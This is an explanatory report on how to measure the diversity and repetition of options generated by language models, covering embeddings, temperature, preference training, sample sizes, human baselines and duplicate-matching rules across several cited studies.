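# Measuring the diversity and repetition of options generated by language models, and the sample sizes this requires

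## What it means for a set of options to be diverse

A language model is a program that generates text in reply to a written request. People often ask one for several answers at once, such as ways to handle a conflict at work, names for a shop, or explanations for an odd measurement. Each answer is an *option*, and the options that someone scores together form an *option set*. Many sets contain fewer distinct options than their length suggests, because some options repeat others in different words. Researchers in several fields study this problem. Since around 1980, psychologists have studied how people think up courses of action. Management researchers compare pools of product ideas, and computer scientists test how much a model's answers vary when it receives the same request many times.

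Take a person whose neighbour's dog barks at night. A model might return a list like this one, made up for illustration:

1. Talk to the neighbour about the barking.
2. Knock on the neighbour's door and explain that the dog keeps you awake.
3. Wear earplugs.
4. Run a fan to cover the noise.
5. Report the barking to the city.
6. Offer to walk the dog in the evening, so that it sleeps at night.
7. Bark back through the wall.

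Options 1 and 2 are *near-duplicates*: the wording differs and the advice is the same.

### Four questions about one list

We can ask four separate questions about a list of options: how many different options it contains, how much they differ from each other, whether they cover what people would think of, and whether they are good.

A reader who merges options 1 and 2 counts six distinct options. A reader who also groups the earplugs and the fan as ways to "block the noise" counts five. Neither is wrong, so a count is meaningful only when it is reported with the rule used to merge options.

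Counting distinct options ignores how similar they are. If a white-noise app, thick curtains and noise-cancelling headphones replaced the talk, the report and the dog walk, the list would still hold six different options, but all except one would block or mask noise. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) describes the diversity of a group, roughly, as the average rarity of its members, where an output is rare if neither it nor anything similar comes up often. It also notes that people disagree about which similarities matter. Earplugs and a fan, for instance, are hardly interchangeable for someone who cannot bear anything in their ears.

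Measuring how much of the possible range a list covers requires a reference from outside the list. None of the options above involves sleeping in another room or finding the owner a dog trainer, and a reader notices the gap only by thinking of those options independently. Engelmann and Gettys (1983), in *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, built such a reference by pooling suggestions from twelve graduate students in psychology on how their department could keep attracting strong students. They merged the 392 suggestions into 180 different ones and arranged these in a tree of broad categories and narrower branches. The narrowest individual list covered 8 branches of this tree, and the broadest covered 26. Three of the twelve students suggested nothing about life outside the classroom. The pool is a lower bound on the options that exist, since a thirteenth student would probably have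 added to it.

The quality of the options also matters. Option 7 adds one to the count and is far from every other option, but it would not help. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, give the extreme example of random text, which is as diverse as text can be but useless. They therefore give credit for variety only among outputs that are good enough.

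Diversity also differs from novelty, which compares a single option with what already exists. Seven versions of one unheard-of gadget would be novel but not diverse. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) uses quality and novelty to describe one idea, similarity to describe a pair, and diversity to describe a set. In its data on products for college students, raters found ideas from GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, only slightly less novel than ideas from business students (36 to 37% against 41% on the rating scale), but the GPT-4 ideas were far more similar to one another.

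### Why the set matters more than the single option

A person choosing from a list takes one option and drops the rest, so a bad option does little harm beyond the time it takes to read. Terwiesch and colleagues conclude that success in product development depends on the best idea, not the average one. The expected quality of the best idea rises with the number of ideas, their average quality, and the spread in their quality. A duplicate doesn't help with any of these. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of five independent options is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above it. If a list of ten contains only five different options, the average for its best option is still 1.16.

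A less diverse set can still contain more of the best options. Terwiesch and colleagues tested 400 product ideas with potential customers, half from GPT-4 and half from students, and GPT-4's ideas took 35 of the top 40 places. The student ideas least similar to GPT-4's also tended to attract less interest from customers. At least on this task, the higher average quality of GPT-4's ideas more than made up for their smaller range. A diversity score alone therefore cannot show that the person choosing ended up with a better option.

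A measure of diversity can show when a set of options risks missing a whole region of possibilities. This matters in advice on decisions because, as Engelmann and Gettys note, even an expert judge can choose nothing better than the best action on the list. People's own lists tend to be short. *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them*, which reports nine experiments with 3,972 US residents, describes how a few good candidates come quickly to mind out of a huge number of possibilities. A model adds little if it offers the same few candidates that people have already thought of.

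Omissions matter more when the options are research hypotheses, because researchers won't test an explanation that nobody has listed. Expertise doesn't reliably prevent these omissions. Engelmann and Gettys cite earlier studies in which car mechanics and curriculum advisers produced sets of explanations nearly as incomplete as those of non-experts.

Moral dilemmas have no agreed scale for judging which option is best. Someone who learns that a friend's husband is having an affair may think only of telling her or keeping quiet, and overlook the option of giving the husband a week to tell her himself. People weigh honesty and loyalty differently, so a set that leaves out one side's answer fails the readers on that side, however good the other options are.

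### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Comparing thousands of options by hand takes too long, so most studies convert each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers built so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Terwiesch and colleagues, whose embeddings have 512 numbers, illustrate this with three products: an adjustable book holder called BookBuddy, a laptop riser, and a strap that fastens a water bottle to a backpack. The embeddings of the book holder and the riser are close together, since both products prop up something to read at a comfortable angle, while the strap's embedding is far from both.

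*Cosine similarity* measures how closely two embeddings point the same way, with 1 meaning exactly the same direction. In a simplified example, an embedding has just two numbers, one for how much an option involves the neighbour and one for how much it blocks sound. (The numbers in a real embedding have no such labels.) "Talk to the neighbour" is (4, 1), "knock on the door" is (3, 1) and "wear earplugs" is (1, 4). The calculation multiplies two embeddings number by number, adds up the products, and divides by the product of their lengths. For talking and earplugs this gives (4×1 + 1×4) / (√17 × √17) = 8/17, or 0.47. For talking and knocking it gives 13 / (√17 × √10), or 0.997. One minus the similarity serves as a distance.

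The scale of similarity scores depends on the embedding model and the kind of text, so a set that scores 0.8 in one study is not necessarily more repetitive than a set that scores 0.4 in another.

### How a model produces an option

A model writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the request and the text so far. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Because of this process, called *sampling*, the same request can produce different answers in two *sessions*, meaning conversations that each start with no record of the other.

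How much a model's answers differ between sessions depends on how lopsided their probabilities are. According to the forum post *Training language models for controlled stochasticity*, Alibaba's 2025 model Qwen3 picks Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday. At that rate, five fresh sessions would all produce Wednesday about one time in three.

*Temperature* is a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the draw. If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. At 0.5 they become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 2 about 47%, 33% and 19%. Near 0, the top token is almost always drawn. The software raises each probability to the power of one over the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) covers several related settings, some of which exclude unlikely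 tokens.

However, temperature acts on tokens, and a different token often changes only the wording. When Terwiesch and colleagues raised the temperature of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from August 2024, from 0 to 1, the average distance between its product ideas rose only from 0.618 to 0.679. Above 1, the text often turned into nonsense. The distance is well above zero even at temperature 0 because the model writes its ideas as a list, so each idea follows different text.

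Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, at temperature 1. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the answers had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers to different requests. When 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, their 1,250 answers formed two visible clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

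Within a list, repetition can take the form of returning to an earlier cluster of options. *Different Trajectories through Option Space in Humans and LLMs* (Dracheva and Phillips, 2024) found that GPT-3, now a historical model, did this often, while people moved through the possibilities more steadily. GPT-4 returned to earlier clusters less often than people did.

### Why preference training may narrow the output

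Developers first train a *base model* to predict large amounts of text. They usually then fine-tune it on example answers, followed by preference training, in which people or other models compare answers. This training makes the favoured kind of answer more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model.

This procedure can make a slightly preferred answer almost the only one the model gives. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard result that, at the optimum, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the reward for the answer and β grows as the penalty weakens. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the better-rewarded one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other when β is 10, and about 148 times as likely when β is 50. If 55%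 of raters lean one way on a question of values, the trained model may almost always give their answer.

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason why rewards would favour the same answers repeatedly: raters like familiar text. Among 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, the answer with the higher probability under a base model tended to be rated more helpful. When answers are equally good, this bias acts like a lower temperature, pushing the output toward the answers that were already most typical. But typical answers may also be clearer, and raters could have preferred them for that reason even when both answers were equally correct.

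Direct comparisons mostly show a loss of diversity, but they do not show that preference training alone causes it. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) compared small open models from 2023 and 2024 and generally found less variety after preference training, though most of those models had learned from another model's judgments rather than people's. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed Olmo 3, an open model family, through each stage of post-training. One version lost 62% of the base model's diversity of meaning during fine-tuning on examples and only 4% more during preference training. A version with broader training data lost 38% and 23% in the same two stages. In the finished models, 16 answers to one request amounted to about 1.8 different answers, compared with 3.4 for the base model, although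 the wording was at least as varied.

Shypula and colleagues, however, found that preference-trained models gave more variety when only good outputs were counted, because many more of their outputs were good. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are too varied for their task, depending on the dataset. Narrowing is common, but anyone who needs to know whether it affects a particular model and task has to measure it.

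### Sample size, power and the unit of replication

*Sample size* is the number of observations behind a result. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of that number, so halving the error takes four times as many observations. Observations are easy to overcount in option sets. Fifty options form 1,225 pairs, but each option appears in 49 of them, and computing more similarities from the same fifty options adds no new evidence about the model.

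*Statistical power* is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Suppose people find the sets from one prompt more varied than those from another 60% of the time. A study with 20 independent judgments would have only about a one-in-eight chance of reaching the usual 5% threshold of significance, so a non-significant result would be weak evidence that no difference exists. A significant result favoring the first prompt would require at least 15 of the 20 judgments, or 75%, so it would overstate the difference.

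The *unit of replication* is whatever was independently repeated, such as a session, a task or a rater, and the number of these units is the real sample size. Two hundred options from ten sessions on one task are closer to ten observations than to two hundred, and closer to one if the claim is about tasks in general. Terwiesch and colleagues pooled five datasets with more than 5,000 ideas to test whether model ideas are more alike than human ones. They estimated a difference of 0.090 in similarity, with only about four degrees of freedom because the analysis estimates one average from five datasets. Their published 95% interval, 0.038 to 0.142, has a width that would be appropriate for a large sample. With four degrees of freedom, the same estimate and standard error give a wider interval of roughly 0.016 to 0.164.

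## Collecting the options to be measured

A diversity score depends on both the model and how the options were collected. The person running the test decides whether to collect the options in one list or across many sessions, how many to collect, which model and temperature to use, and which people to compare the model with. The choice between lists and sessions alone can change the score about as much as switching models.

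### One list or many sessions

Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4o write 20 lists of 100 product ideas, then drew 100 ideas at random from the resulting 2,000. The *mean pairwise distance* of this set (one minus cosine similarity, averaged over all pairs) was 0.679. When they instead requested each idea in a new session, the distance fell to 0.452, lower than for any model they tested with lists.

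The likely reason is the *context*, the text that the model processes before it produces the next token. When GPT-4o writes the fortieth idea in a list, its context includes the first thirty-nine. Lists of different ideas rarely continue with a repeat, so ideas already on the list become improbable and less obvious ones take their place. A new session starts without the earlier ideas, so the most probable idea in the first session is just as probable in the hundredth, and it keeps recurring.

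The 0.679 mostly compares ideas from different lists, such as idea 40 of one and idea 85 of another. A random draw of 100 ideas from 20 lists contains 4,950 pairs, and only about 245 of them (5%) come from the same list. The score shows that long lists go beyond the model's first answers, but it is weak evidence of how varied any one list would look to its reader.

Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) separately checked this explanation in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*. They collected ideas for fitness products from 99 people and 99 GPT-4o sessions. Each person or session gave ten ideas, one at a time, with the earlier ones visible. A model then assigned every idea one category for its industry context, one for the psychological need it served and one for its product form. The distance between two ideas was the number of these three dimensions on which they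 differed.

GPT-4o's first ideas differed from one another on 1.55 dimensions on average, compared with 2.05 when all ten ideas from each session were included. People's ideas varied about equally in both cases, differing on 2.39 and 2.40 dimensions. A study that collected only first ideas would therefore have found a human-model gap of 0.84 dimensions, while one that collected all ten would have found a gap of 0.35.

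The right design depends on the use. If a thousand students each ask a chatbot for a business idea and take the first one, separate sessions show how many will get the same idea. If one person wants a list to choose from, each list needs its own score, averaged over many sessions. Drawing options from several lists, as Terwiesch and colleagues did, suits a company that runs the request many times and merges the results. A study can serve all three purposes by collecting, for example, 30 sessions of ten options and recording each option's session and position.

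### How many options to collect

Set size matters most for counts. Deng and colleagues counted the combinations of context, need and form that appeared in sets of different sizes:

| Set | People | GPT-4o | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 first ideas | 9.0 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| 100 ideas (10 people or sessions) | 59.2 | 39.5 | 1.5 |
| 990 ideas (99 people or sessions) | 208 | 89 | 2.3 |

Both sources produced fewer new combinations as the sets grew, but GPT-4o ran out of new ones sooner, so the gap was widest in the largest sets. Counts from sets of different sizes are therefore not comparable. Deng and colleagues had only 83 people in one of their later groups, so they cut all the other groups to 83.

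A mean pairwise distance is an average, so it does not automatically grow as more options are drawn from the same source. It can still depend on list length, because a list of 100 contains later ideas that are missing from a list of ten. If users will see five suggestions, the test should request five.

Lists can also be too long for the model's context. The version of GPT-4 that Terwiesch and colleagues used had room for roughly 80 ideas. To reach 100, they asked it to briefly summarize its earlier ideas, included the summaries in the next request, and told it not to repeat those ideas. Otherwise, the first ideas would have dropped out of the context, and the model could have repeated them as new ones.

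One option per source is too few. Terwiesch and colleagues had to exclude an earlier study from their reanalysis because its public data contained only one idea per model.

### Temperature

Raising the temperature had a much smaller effect than changing how ideas were collected. Terwiesch and colleagues found that the distance for GPT-4o rose from 0.618 at temperature 0 to 0.679 at temperature 1. That rise is about a quarter of the difference between lists and single-idea sessions. Nearly all of it came between temperatures 0.5 and 1. At 0.5 the distance was 0.626, and its difference from the value at 0 could be due to chance.

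Deng and colleagues found that raising GPT-4o's temperature from 1 to 1.5 increased the number of combinations in 990 ideas only from 89 to 97, whereas people reached 209 in the same analysis. At a temperature of 2, the text was garbled too often to categorise.

Both experiments tested temperature with the model's earlier ideas in its context. Temperature should matter more when each session produces only one idea, because then only random sampling makes the sessions differ. Near temperature 0, a hundred such sessions would all return almost the same idea.

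A test meant to describe ordinary use should keep the temperature that users get by default and report it, since defaults change. The suggested temperature for GPT-4 was 0.7 in May 2023, while the GPT-4o default in these studies was 1. GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, has no temperature setting.

### Choosing a model, or several

Terwiesch and colleagues gave several models the same task and scored 100 ideas from each source:

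| Source | Release | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|
| Business students | – | 0.773 |
| Pool of four vendors' models | – | 0.763 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 0.756 |
| Gemini Pro 2.0 | February 2025 | 0.752 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 0.752 |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 0.700 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | June 2024 | 0.682 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | June 2023 | 0.680 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 0.679 |
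| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.585 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 0.495 |

These models are all old by now, but the table shows that general ability predicts variety poorly. The small GPT-3.5 Turbo matched GPT-4o. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini are both *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, but R1 came near the top and o3-mini came last because a disproportionate number of its ideas centred on desk organizers.

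The pool combined 25 ideas each from GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro 2.0, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Its score was 0.010 below the students', with a 95% interval from 0.022 below to 0.002 above. Any shortfall on this measure was small, but a non-significant difference is not enough to establish Terwiesch and colleagues' claim that the pool was as good as humans.

Pooling works because ideas from different models are further apart than ideas from the same model. Within a single model, ideas are 0.736 apart on average across the four models. About three quarters of the pairs in the pool combine ideas from two vendors, so these pairs must be roughly 0.77 apart for the whole pool to average 0.763. That is about the distance between two student ideas. The pool scored only 0.007 higher than GPT-4 Turbo alone, so pooling mainly helps people who do not know in advance which model is the most varied.

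### The human baseline

A *human baseline* is the set of human-written options that a model's set is compared with. Terwiesch and colleagues drew theirs from a pool of several hundred ideas contributed by 50 MBA students in a 2021 product design course. They sampled 200 ideas, or about four per student.

The ideas in this baseline draw on the jobs, hobbies and annoyances of fifty people, while each model's set comes from one model. The comparison is sensible for a company considering whether a model could replace an innovation contest. But it cannot show that a model's list is narrower than one person's, and someone who asks a chatbot for ideas would usually have thought alone otherwise.

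The same mismatch affects all five datasets in the reanalysis by Terwiesch and colleagues:

- product ideas from their own students and GPT-4;
- two sets from a contest on reusing and recycling materials, one of problems and one of solutions, each with 54 human entries and 30 GPT-4 entries per prompting method;
- 1,781 answers from 151 US adults and 1,710 from GPT-4 about the consequences of imagined events;
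- 774 ideas from 42 Dutch students and 781 from GPT-3 on the Alternate Uses Task, a psychology test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects.

The models' ideas were more alike than the human ideas in all 16 comparisons, with effect sizes from d = 0.38 for GPT-3 to d = 5.54 for one of the GPT-4 methods in the contest. The comparisons are not all independent, because 12 of them reuse the two human sets from the contest. None involves a model newer than GPT-4.

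The Cohen's *d* of 5.54 corresponds to a rise in similarity from 0.382 to 0.678, a big difference that is easier to interpret in these original units. Cohen's *d* is the difference divided by a standard deviation, and 0.8 conventionally counts as large. Here *d* is so high partly because the standard deviation is only about 0.05, since it describes each idea's average similarity to all the others in its set, and such averages vary little.

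Writing style explains part of the gap between GPT-4 and the students. The students used questions, exclamations and personal stories, while GPT-4 wrote uniform product descriptions. When Terwiesch and colleagues had another model rewrite all the ideas in one style, the gap shrank from 0.193 to 0.154, so about 80% remained.

Another problem with new baselines is that people may use a chatbot to write their answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) ran a small pilot with three prompts for *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, but did not use the answers because they suspected that models had written most of them. Deng and colleagues recorded how long participants spent on other screens and excluded anyone who was away for more than 10% of the session, which left 99 of 121 people. This check would miss someone using a chatbot on their phone. The 2021 student ideas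 avoid the problem because they predate widespread chatbot use, but researchers cannot collect more of them.

### Why one model falls short of a crowd

Deng and colleagues matched 99 people with 99 model sessions to separate two possible causes of low diversity. One is *fixation*, in which early ideas limit later ones within a session. If an early idea is a smart device that tracks progress, for example, the next ideas may also combine sensors with feedback. The other is that different sessions do not come from different individuals. A birdwatcher might propose a hiking app that follows seasonal migration, and a software engineer who dislikes exercise might propose turning workouts into a game. But a model's training merges text from millions of such people into one set of probabilities, and every session draws from that set.

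Deng and colleagues measured fixation by counting how many new categories each further idea added to a session. The maximum is three, one per dimension. People's ideas added 1.020 on average and GPT-4o's added 1.023. Within a session, the model's ideas therefore covered about as broad a range as a person's, and both averages were far below the maximum.

Ten people's first ideas covered an average of 14.3 of the 28 categories, while the first ideas from ten GPT-4o sessions covered 8.7. Ten identical ideas would still cover three categories, so the model's figure is closer to complete repetition than it may look. Most of GPT-4o's shortfall seems to come from sessions starting with similar ideas and continuing with similar ones, rather than from individual lists being unusually narrow.

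Earlier ideas in the context can make a model less likely to repeat an idea exactly while also keeping it on the same theme, so fixation is consistent with the finding that lists help a model avoid repeats. In the product ideas of Terwiesch and colleagues, the reduction in repeats evidently outweighed the fixation, since the lists contained far more variety than fresh starts did.

The experiment shows where the gap arises, but not what in the model's training causes it. Training on many people's combined text would make sessions start alike, and so would preference training that favours one typical answer. Deng and colleagues suggest that both contribute, but their data cannot separate the two effects.

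### How similar are different models?

If each model gave its own characteristic answers, people using different models would still collectively see a wide range. Jiang and colleagues tested whether models differ in this way using Infinity-Chat, a collection of open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. For each request, they pooled 50 answers from each of 25 models and selected the 50 answers most similar to one another. Those 50 came from about eight different models on average.

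Jiang and colleagues read this as strong convergence, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the number needs reference values. The 50 most similar answers would all come from one model if each model had its own distinct style, and from about 22 models if the models were interchangeable, as in a random draw. Eight is between one and 22, closer to one. Nobody has measured the equivalent number for 25 groups of people.

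The study's similarity scores have a related weakness, because the study compares them with scores for answers to different requests, which have almost nothing in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". Depending on how they separated the ideas, these pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% exceeded 0.8, the level Jiang and colleagues treated as a sign of convergence. In the original data, 61% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. The stricter comparison therefore still shows some convergence, but much less than the original one suggested.

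The study's two clusters of metaphors about time, river and weaver, also made the answers look less concentrated on one idea than they were. Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label what each metaphor compared time to, using answers from 43 of the original models. The river appeared in 90% of the answers and weaving in only 3%, and many rarer comparisons made up the rest. Time was also among the least varied of twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested on newer models. People might repeat themselves on this topic too, since the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time.

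### Are newer models more varied?

Terwiesch and colleagues conclude that models are getting better at producing varied ideas, although unevenly. Their evidence is weak because it depends heavily on the low score of the original GPT-4. That model's ideas came from a single running list at temperature 0.7, whereas each later model produced 20 lists at its own default settings. Without the original GPT-4, a straight line fitted to the scores of the remaining eight models slopes slightly downward, though only because of o3-mini.

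Deng and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they repeated their procedure with two 2026 models. Across all sessions, GPT-5.6 Sol produced 68 combinations and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 63, compared with 89 for GPT-4o and 208 for people. Ten first ideas from Gemini covered 9.1 categories, about the same as GPT-4o's 8.7, but ten from GPT-5.6 Sol covered only 4.2. Since the minimum is three, most of its sessions must have started with nearly the same kind of product. Deng and colleagues say that the problem of similar starting points is growing as models advance, but only GPT-5.6 Sol supports this, and they ran it at a low reasoning setting.

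In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) covered many more models and found a decline. They gave 100 Infinity-Chat requests and ten Alternate Uses Task objects to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, and collected one answer per prompt from each model. They then grouped the models into nine successive release periods and measured the distance between answers from different providers within each period.

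The average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the Alternate Uses Task, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on Infinity-Chat. Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times, varying which model represented each provider, and the distance fell every time. But every repetition used the same prompts, so the larger decline is still based on ten objects.

This result does not directly contradict Terwiesch and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Patel and colleagues compared models with each other and treated each list of uses as one text, so they could not measure how varied the uses within each list were. Two models could both write more varied lists than their predecessors and still be more similar to each other than those predecessors were, if both had come to cover the same range of uses.

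When two models answer the same prompt independently, the expected distance between their answers is at least the average of the two models' own session-to-session distances. A model whose answers vary widely will often give answers far from the other model's. The decline in distance between models that Patel and colleagues found therefore lowers the upper limit on how much models can vary between sessions, but it does not show that this variation has fallen.

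Schaeffer and colleagues measured that variation, and their results suggest little change. They asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors on twelve topics, using the same embedding model and almost the same settings as Jiang and colleagues. Answers from one model to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.805, in line with the 2025 finding, on different prompts, that it typically exceeds 0.8.

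These studies give no good reason to expect a newer model to be more varied across sessions, and GPT-5.6 Sol shows that it can be much less varied. Pooling models from different providers adds variety only to the extent that the models differ, and they have become more alike. The near-human score of the 2024 and 2025 models may therefore not carry over to a pool of current ones.

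## Deciding when two options are the same

The number of distinct options depends on the rule for when two options are the same, as the barking-dog list showed. People can apply a written rule by hand, software can merge options whose embeddings are similar enough, and a trained classifier or prompted language model can label each pair as the same or different. All of these methods make mistakes, and because a set contains far more pairs of different options than pairs of duplicates, even a low rate of mistaking different options for duplicates can make the count badly wrong.

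### How strict the rule is

*Priced Guidance* (2026), which tests whether models can anticipate research ideas, uses two rules to decide whether a model's proposal matches a real paper. The looser rule requires the same research direction and the same type of contribution. The stricter rule also requires the same central object and the same mechanism. If both were applied to one list of ideas, the looser rule would merge more of them and make the list seem more repetitive.

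*StructSim* (Yang, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) splits an idea into its purpose, mechanism and implementation, and a rule for sameness can be strict about any of these. Two of the paper's ideas for washing clothes with less water use tiny bubbles. In one, the bubbles stick to the dirt and float it away, and in the other, ultrasound shakes the bubbles so that they scrub the dirt loose. These ideas have similar implementations but different mechanisms. Earplugs and a fan, from the barking-dog list, share only a purpose.

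There is often no single correct level of detail for grouping options. *Calibrated?* (2026) merges medical answers that differ only in wording or detail and separates those that recommend different diagnoses or drugs, but acknowledges that several valid groupings can exist. When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled metaphors about time, they merged "conveyor belt" into "train" but kept "ocean" and "tide" apart, though a coarser grouping would have put both under "river". For advice, a sensible test is whether the person choosing would care which of the two options they got.

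Researchers can avoid an all-or-nothing choice by recording intermediate cases. *More of the same?* (2026) sorts pairs of scientific passages into same, similar, different and uncertain. "Same" means that the central claims are nearly equivalent. "Similar" requires a specific shared claim, not just a shared subject. With such labels, a researcher can report one count that merges only the "same" pairs and another that also merges the "similar" ones.

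### A written rule for advice

Kostiuk, Seyfried and Reed (2025) set a strict rule for comparing advice in *Automating Alternative Generation in Decision-Making*. They first split each option into *components*, the smallest actions that someone could take. Two components are the same only if they have the same overall meaning, order of actions, conditions, and people and things.

In one example, an office worker takes a cookie from a bowl in the kitchen, then learns it was part of colleague B's lunch. "Tell B that you took the cookie" differs from "If you value B's friendship, tell the truth", because only the second has a condition. It also differs from telling both B and the HR department, because that involves someone else. Many readers would merge the first two, so this way of distinguishing options produces higher counts than everyday judgment would. Components that exclude each other,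 such as telling B and not telling B, are called "competing". A full option is any set of components that someone could carry out together.

Two annotators applied the rule to comments on 106 posts from r/Advice, a Reddit forum for personal problems. They left out moral dilemmas, requests for medical or legal advice, and very broad questions. For each post they kept a running list and added a component only if nothing on the list matched it. The lists had 14 components on average and ranged from 4 to 44.

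Both annotators worked on 15 of the posts. On average, 36% of the components for a post appeared on only one annotator's list, although the totals were almost identical (49 and 51). Annotators can therefore produce similar counts while disagreeing considerably about what the options are. Some of the disagreement was about what counted as a suggestion rather than which suggestions were the same, since one annotator found advice in 79 of the 148 comments and the other in 120.

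Kostiuk and colleagues then had small language models apply the rule. Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, was given the rule and four worked examples, and judged whether each pair matched. If its answer had the wrong format, Mistral 7B judged the pair instead. On 300 pairs, each with one component from a model and one from Reddit, the matcher agreed with an annotator 92% of the time. Its *precision*, the share of flagged pairs that really match, was 0.77. Its *recall*, the share of real matches that it flags, was 0.96. Its *F1*, which combines the two and is high only if both are high, was 0.86.

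The matcher was part of an evaluation of three small models from 2024:

| Model | Examples in prompt | Distinctiveness | Creativity | Reddit components found | Same, weighted by upvotes | Poster's chosen actions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 1.000 | 1.56 | 3.2% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0.943 | 1.43 | 3.8% | 4.4% | 6.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 0.981 | 1.30 | 1.6% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
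| Llama 3 8B | 5 | 1.000 | 1.13 | 3.5% | 4.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 1.000 | 1.36 | 4.1% | 4.6% | 6.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 | 1.000 | 1.13 | 3.8% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10 | 1.000 | 1.57 | 4.3% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 1.000 | 1.30 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 | 1.000 | 1.12 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 3.9% |

*Distinctiveness* is the number of unique components divided by the number generated, so a list of 20 with two repeats scores 0.9. *Creativity* is the number of generated components that Reddit users had not suggested, divided by the number they had suggested.

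The high distinctiveness scores provide almost no information about repetition, because the matcher had removed duplicates before the scoring. Even the two scores below 1 probably have a cause other than repetition. Their standard deviations across posts, 0.232 and 0.136, are what would result if six posts for Llama 3.1 and two for Gemma 2 scored 0 and all the others scored 1. A score of 0 suggests that the model returned no usable components for that post.

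The models' output matched at most 4.3% of what Reddit users had suggested. Kostiuk and colleagues conclude that the models missed many important components. The strict rule probably lowers this figure, since one added condition prevents a match.

The annotators also rated a random sample of 327 generated components. Of the labels they gave, 77% were "useful", 11% "somewhat useful" and 12% "not useful". The "not useful" share was 22% for prompts without examples and 7% for prompts with them. Only 31 components received ratings from both annotators. With "useful" and "somewhat useful" merged, Cohen's kappa for these components was 0.53, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kostiuk and colleagues acknowledge that two raters are few for such a subjective question, and that they neither tested larger models nor checked for made-up content.

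### The 0.8 threshold

A similarity threshold is much faster to apply than a written rule. Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024), in *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, treated two of GPT-4's product ideas as identical if the cosine similarity of their embeddings was above 0.8. They chose this level by testing, and published some example pairs with comments:

| Pair of products | Similarity | Comment |
|---|---|---|
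| Heated mug, desk lamp with study timer | 0.36 | Different ideas |
| Wristband charger, storage belt | 0.55 | Not too similar |
| Light-up highlighters, desk lamp with study timer | 0.59 | Similar goal |
| Hand-crank charger, binder with a power bank | 0.69 | Very similar problem |
| Gel seat cushion, memory-foam seat cushion | 0.74 | Almost identical |
| Two clothing repair kits with needles, thread and buttons | 0.82 | Identical |

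At a threshold of 0.8, the sewing kits count as one idea and the seat cushions as two, although both cushions make long classes more comfortable. A threshold of 0.7 would merge the cushions, but it would also nearly merge the hand-crank charger with the binder, whose similarity is within 0.01 of that threshold. The similarity scores in these examples have no natural gap at 0.8.

With this threshold, 13.8% of the ideas in GPT-4 sessions of about 1,200 ideas were repeats. The share was 11.7% when the prompt told the model to draft short titles, make them bolder and more different, and then write descriptions.

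In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) also used a threshold of 0.8, which they chose after inspecting pairs by hand, but with a different embedding model. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, generate 4,000 research ideas per topic, and only about 5% (200) remained after they removed duplicates. This does not show that Claude was many times more repetitive than GPT-4, because the embedding models differed and each set of ideas followed one template and addressed one narrow topic, which makes texts similar even when the ideas differ.

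A similarity threshold that works for one request may not work for another. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas, and across 15 of the requests, the typical similarity between such answers ranged from 0.33 to 0.81. At a threshold of 0.8, most pairs of different ideas would count as duplicates for the request with the highest typical similarity.

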